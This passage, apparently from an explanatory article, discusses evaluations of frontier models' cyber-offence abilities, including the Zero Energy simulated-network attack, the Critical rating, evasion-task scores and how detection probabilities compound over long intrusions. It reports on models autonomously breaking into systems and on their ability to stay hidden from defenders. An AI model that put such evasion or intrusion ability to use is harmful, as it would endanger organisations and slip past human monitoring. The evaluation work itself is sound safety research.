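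It is a matter of judgement whether one browser, one operating system and a few other products count as "many" critical systems. Irregular also found that Astra's successes didn't extend to fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account. The two may be using "hardened" differently, or OpenAI's experts may have drawn more capability out of the model than Irregular's standard runs did. If the second explanation is right, this is another benchmark that understated the model's upper limit, but it would also be unclear how much Astra did without human intervention.

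Zero Energy came three months later and fits the second condition more closely, because the models received only a goal and had to work out new techniques. AISI said the result supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. However, the router error gave the models a head start, so the result fits the "start to finish" part of the condition less well.

Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and it first gave the model's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers. A saturated test can be enough for this kind of decision. OpenAI needed to know whether Astra was above a threshold, and a strong success shows that even if the model's upper limit remains unknown. A claim that a model is safely below the threshold needs much harder targets, because only failures on tasks that matter can support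 it.

### From a simulated network to a defended organisation

To repeat Zero Energy against a real company, an attacker would first have to get in and then avoid or outrun the people defending it, neither of which the test measured. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but nobody could investigate an alert, reset a password or disconnect a server.

Detection could make a large difference over a long attack. Suppose each conspicuous action has a 1% chance of prompting a response that stops the intruder. An attack with 200 such actions would escape a response only

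0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

of the time. But testers can't simply discount Zero Energy's success rate in this way. The models had no reason to be quiet, and they might have taken fewer or less obvious steps if alerts had cost them anything.

Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks and Sol averaged 51%, which is some evidence that the large improvement in breaking into systems didn't come with an improvement in staying hidden. Later models may get better at evasion, and even without that, an attack that takes five hours overnight could be over before anyone reads the alerts.

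Real organisations can also be easier targets than Zero Energy. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks without help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. A range with strong settings and no defenders falls between a neglected company and a well-guarded one, and a success rate on it can't be converted into a rate for either.

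Better tests would include the missing defences. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and Irregular is considering challenges in which the model must reach its goal without triggering specified alerts. Such tests will have to keep the defenders' behaviour constant, because an equally skilled model would score lower against a more attentive team.
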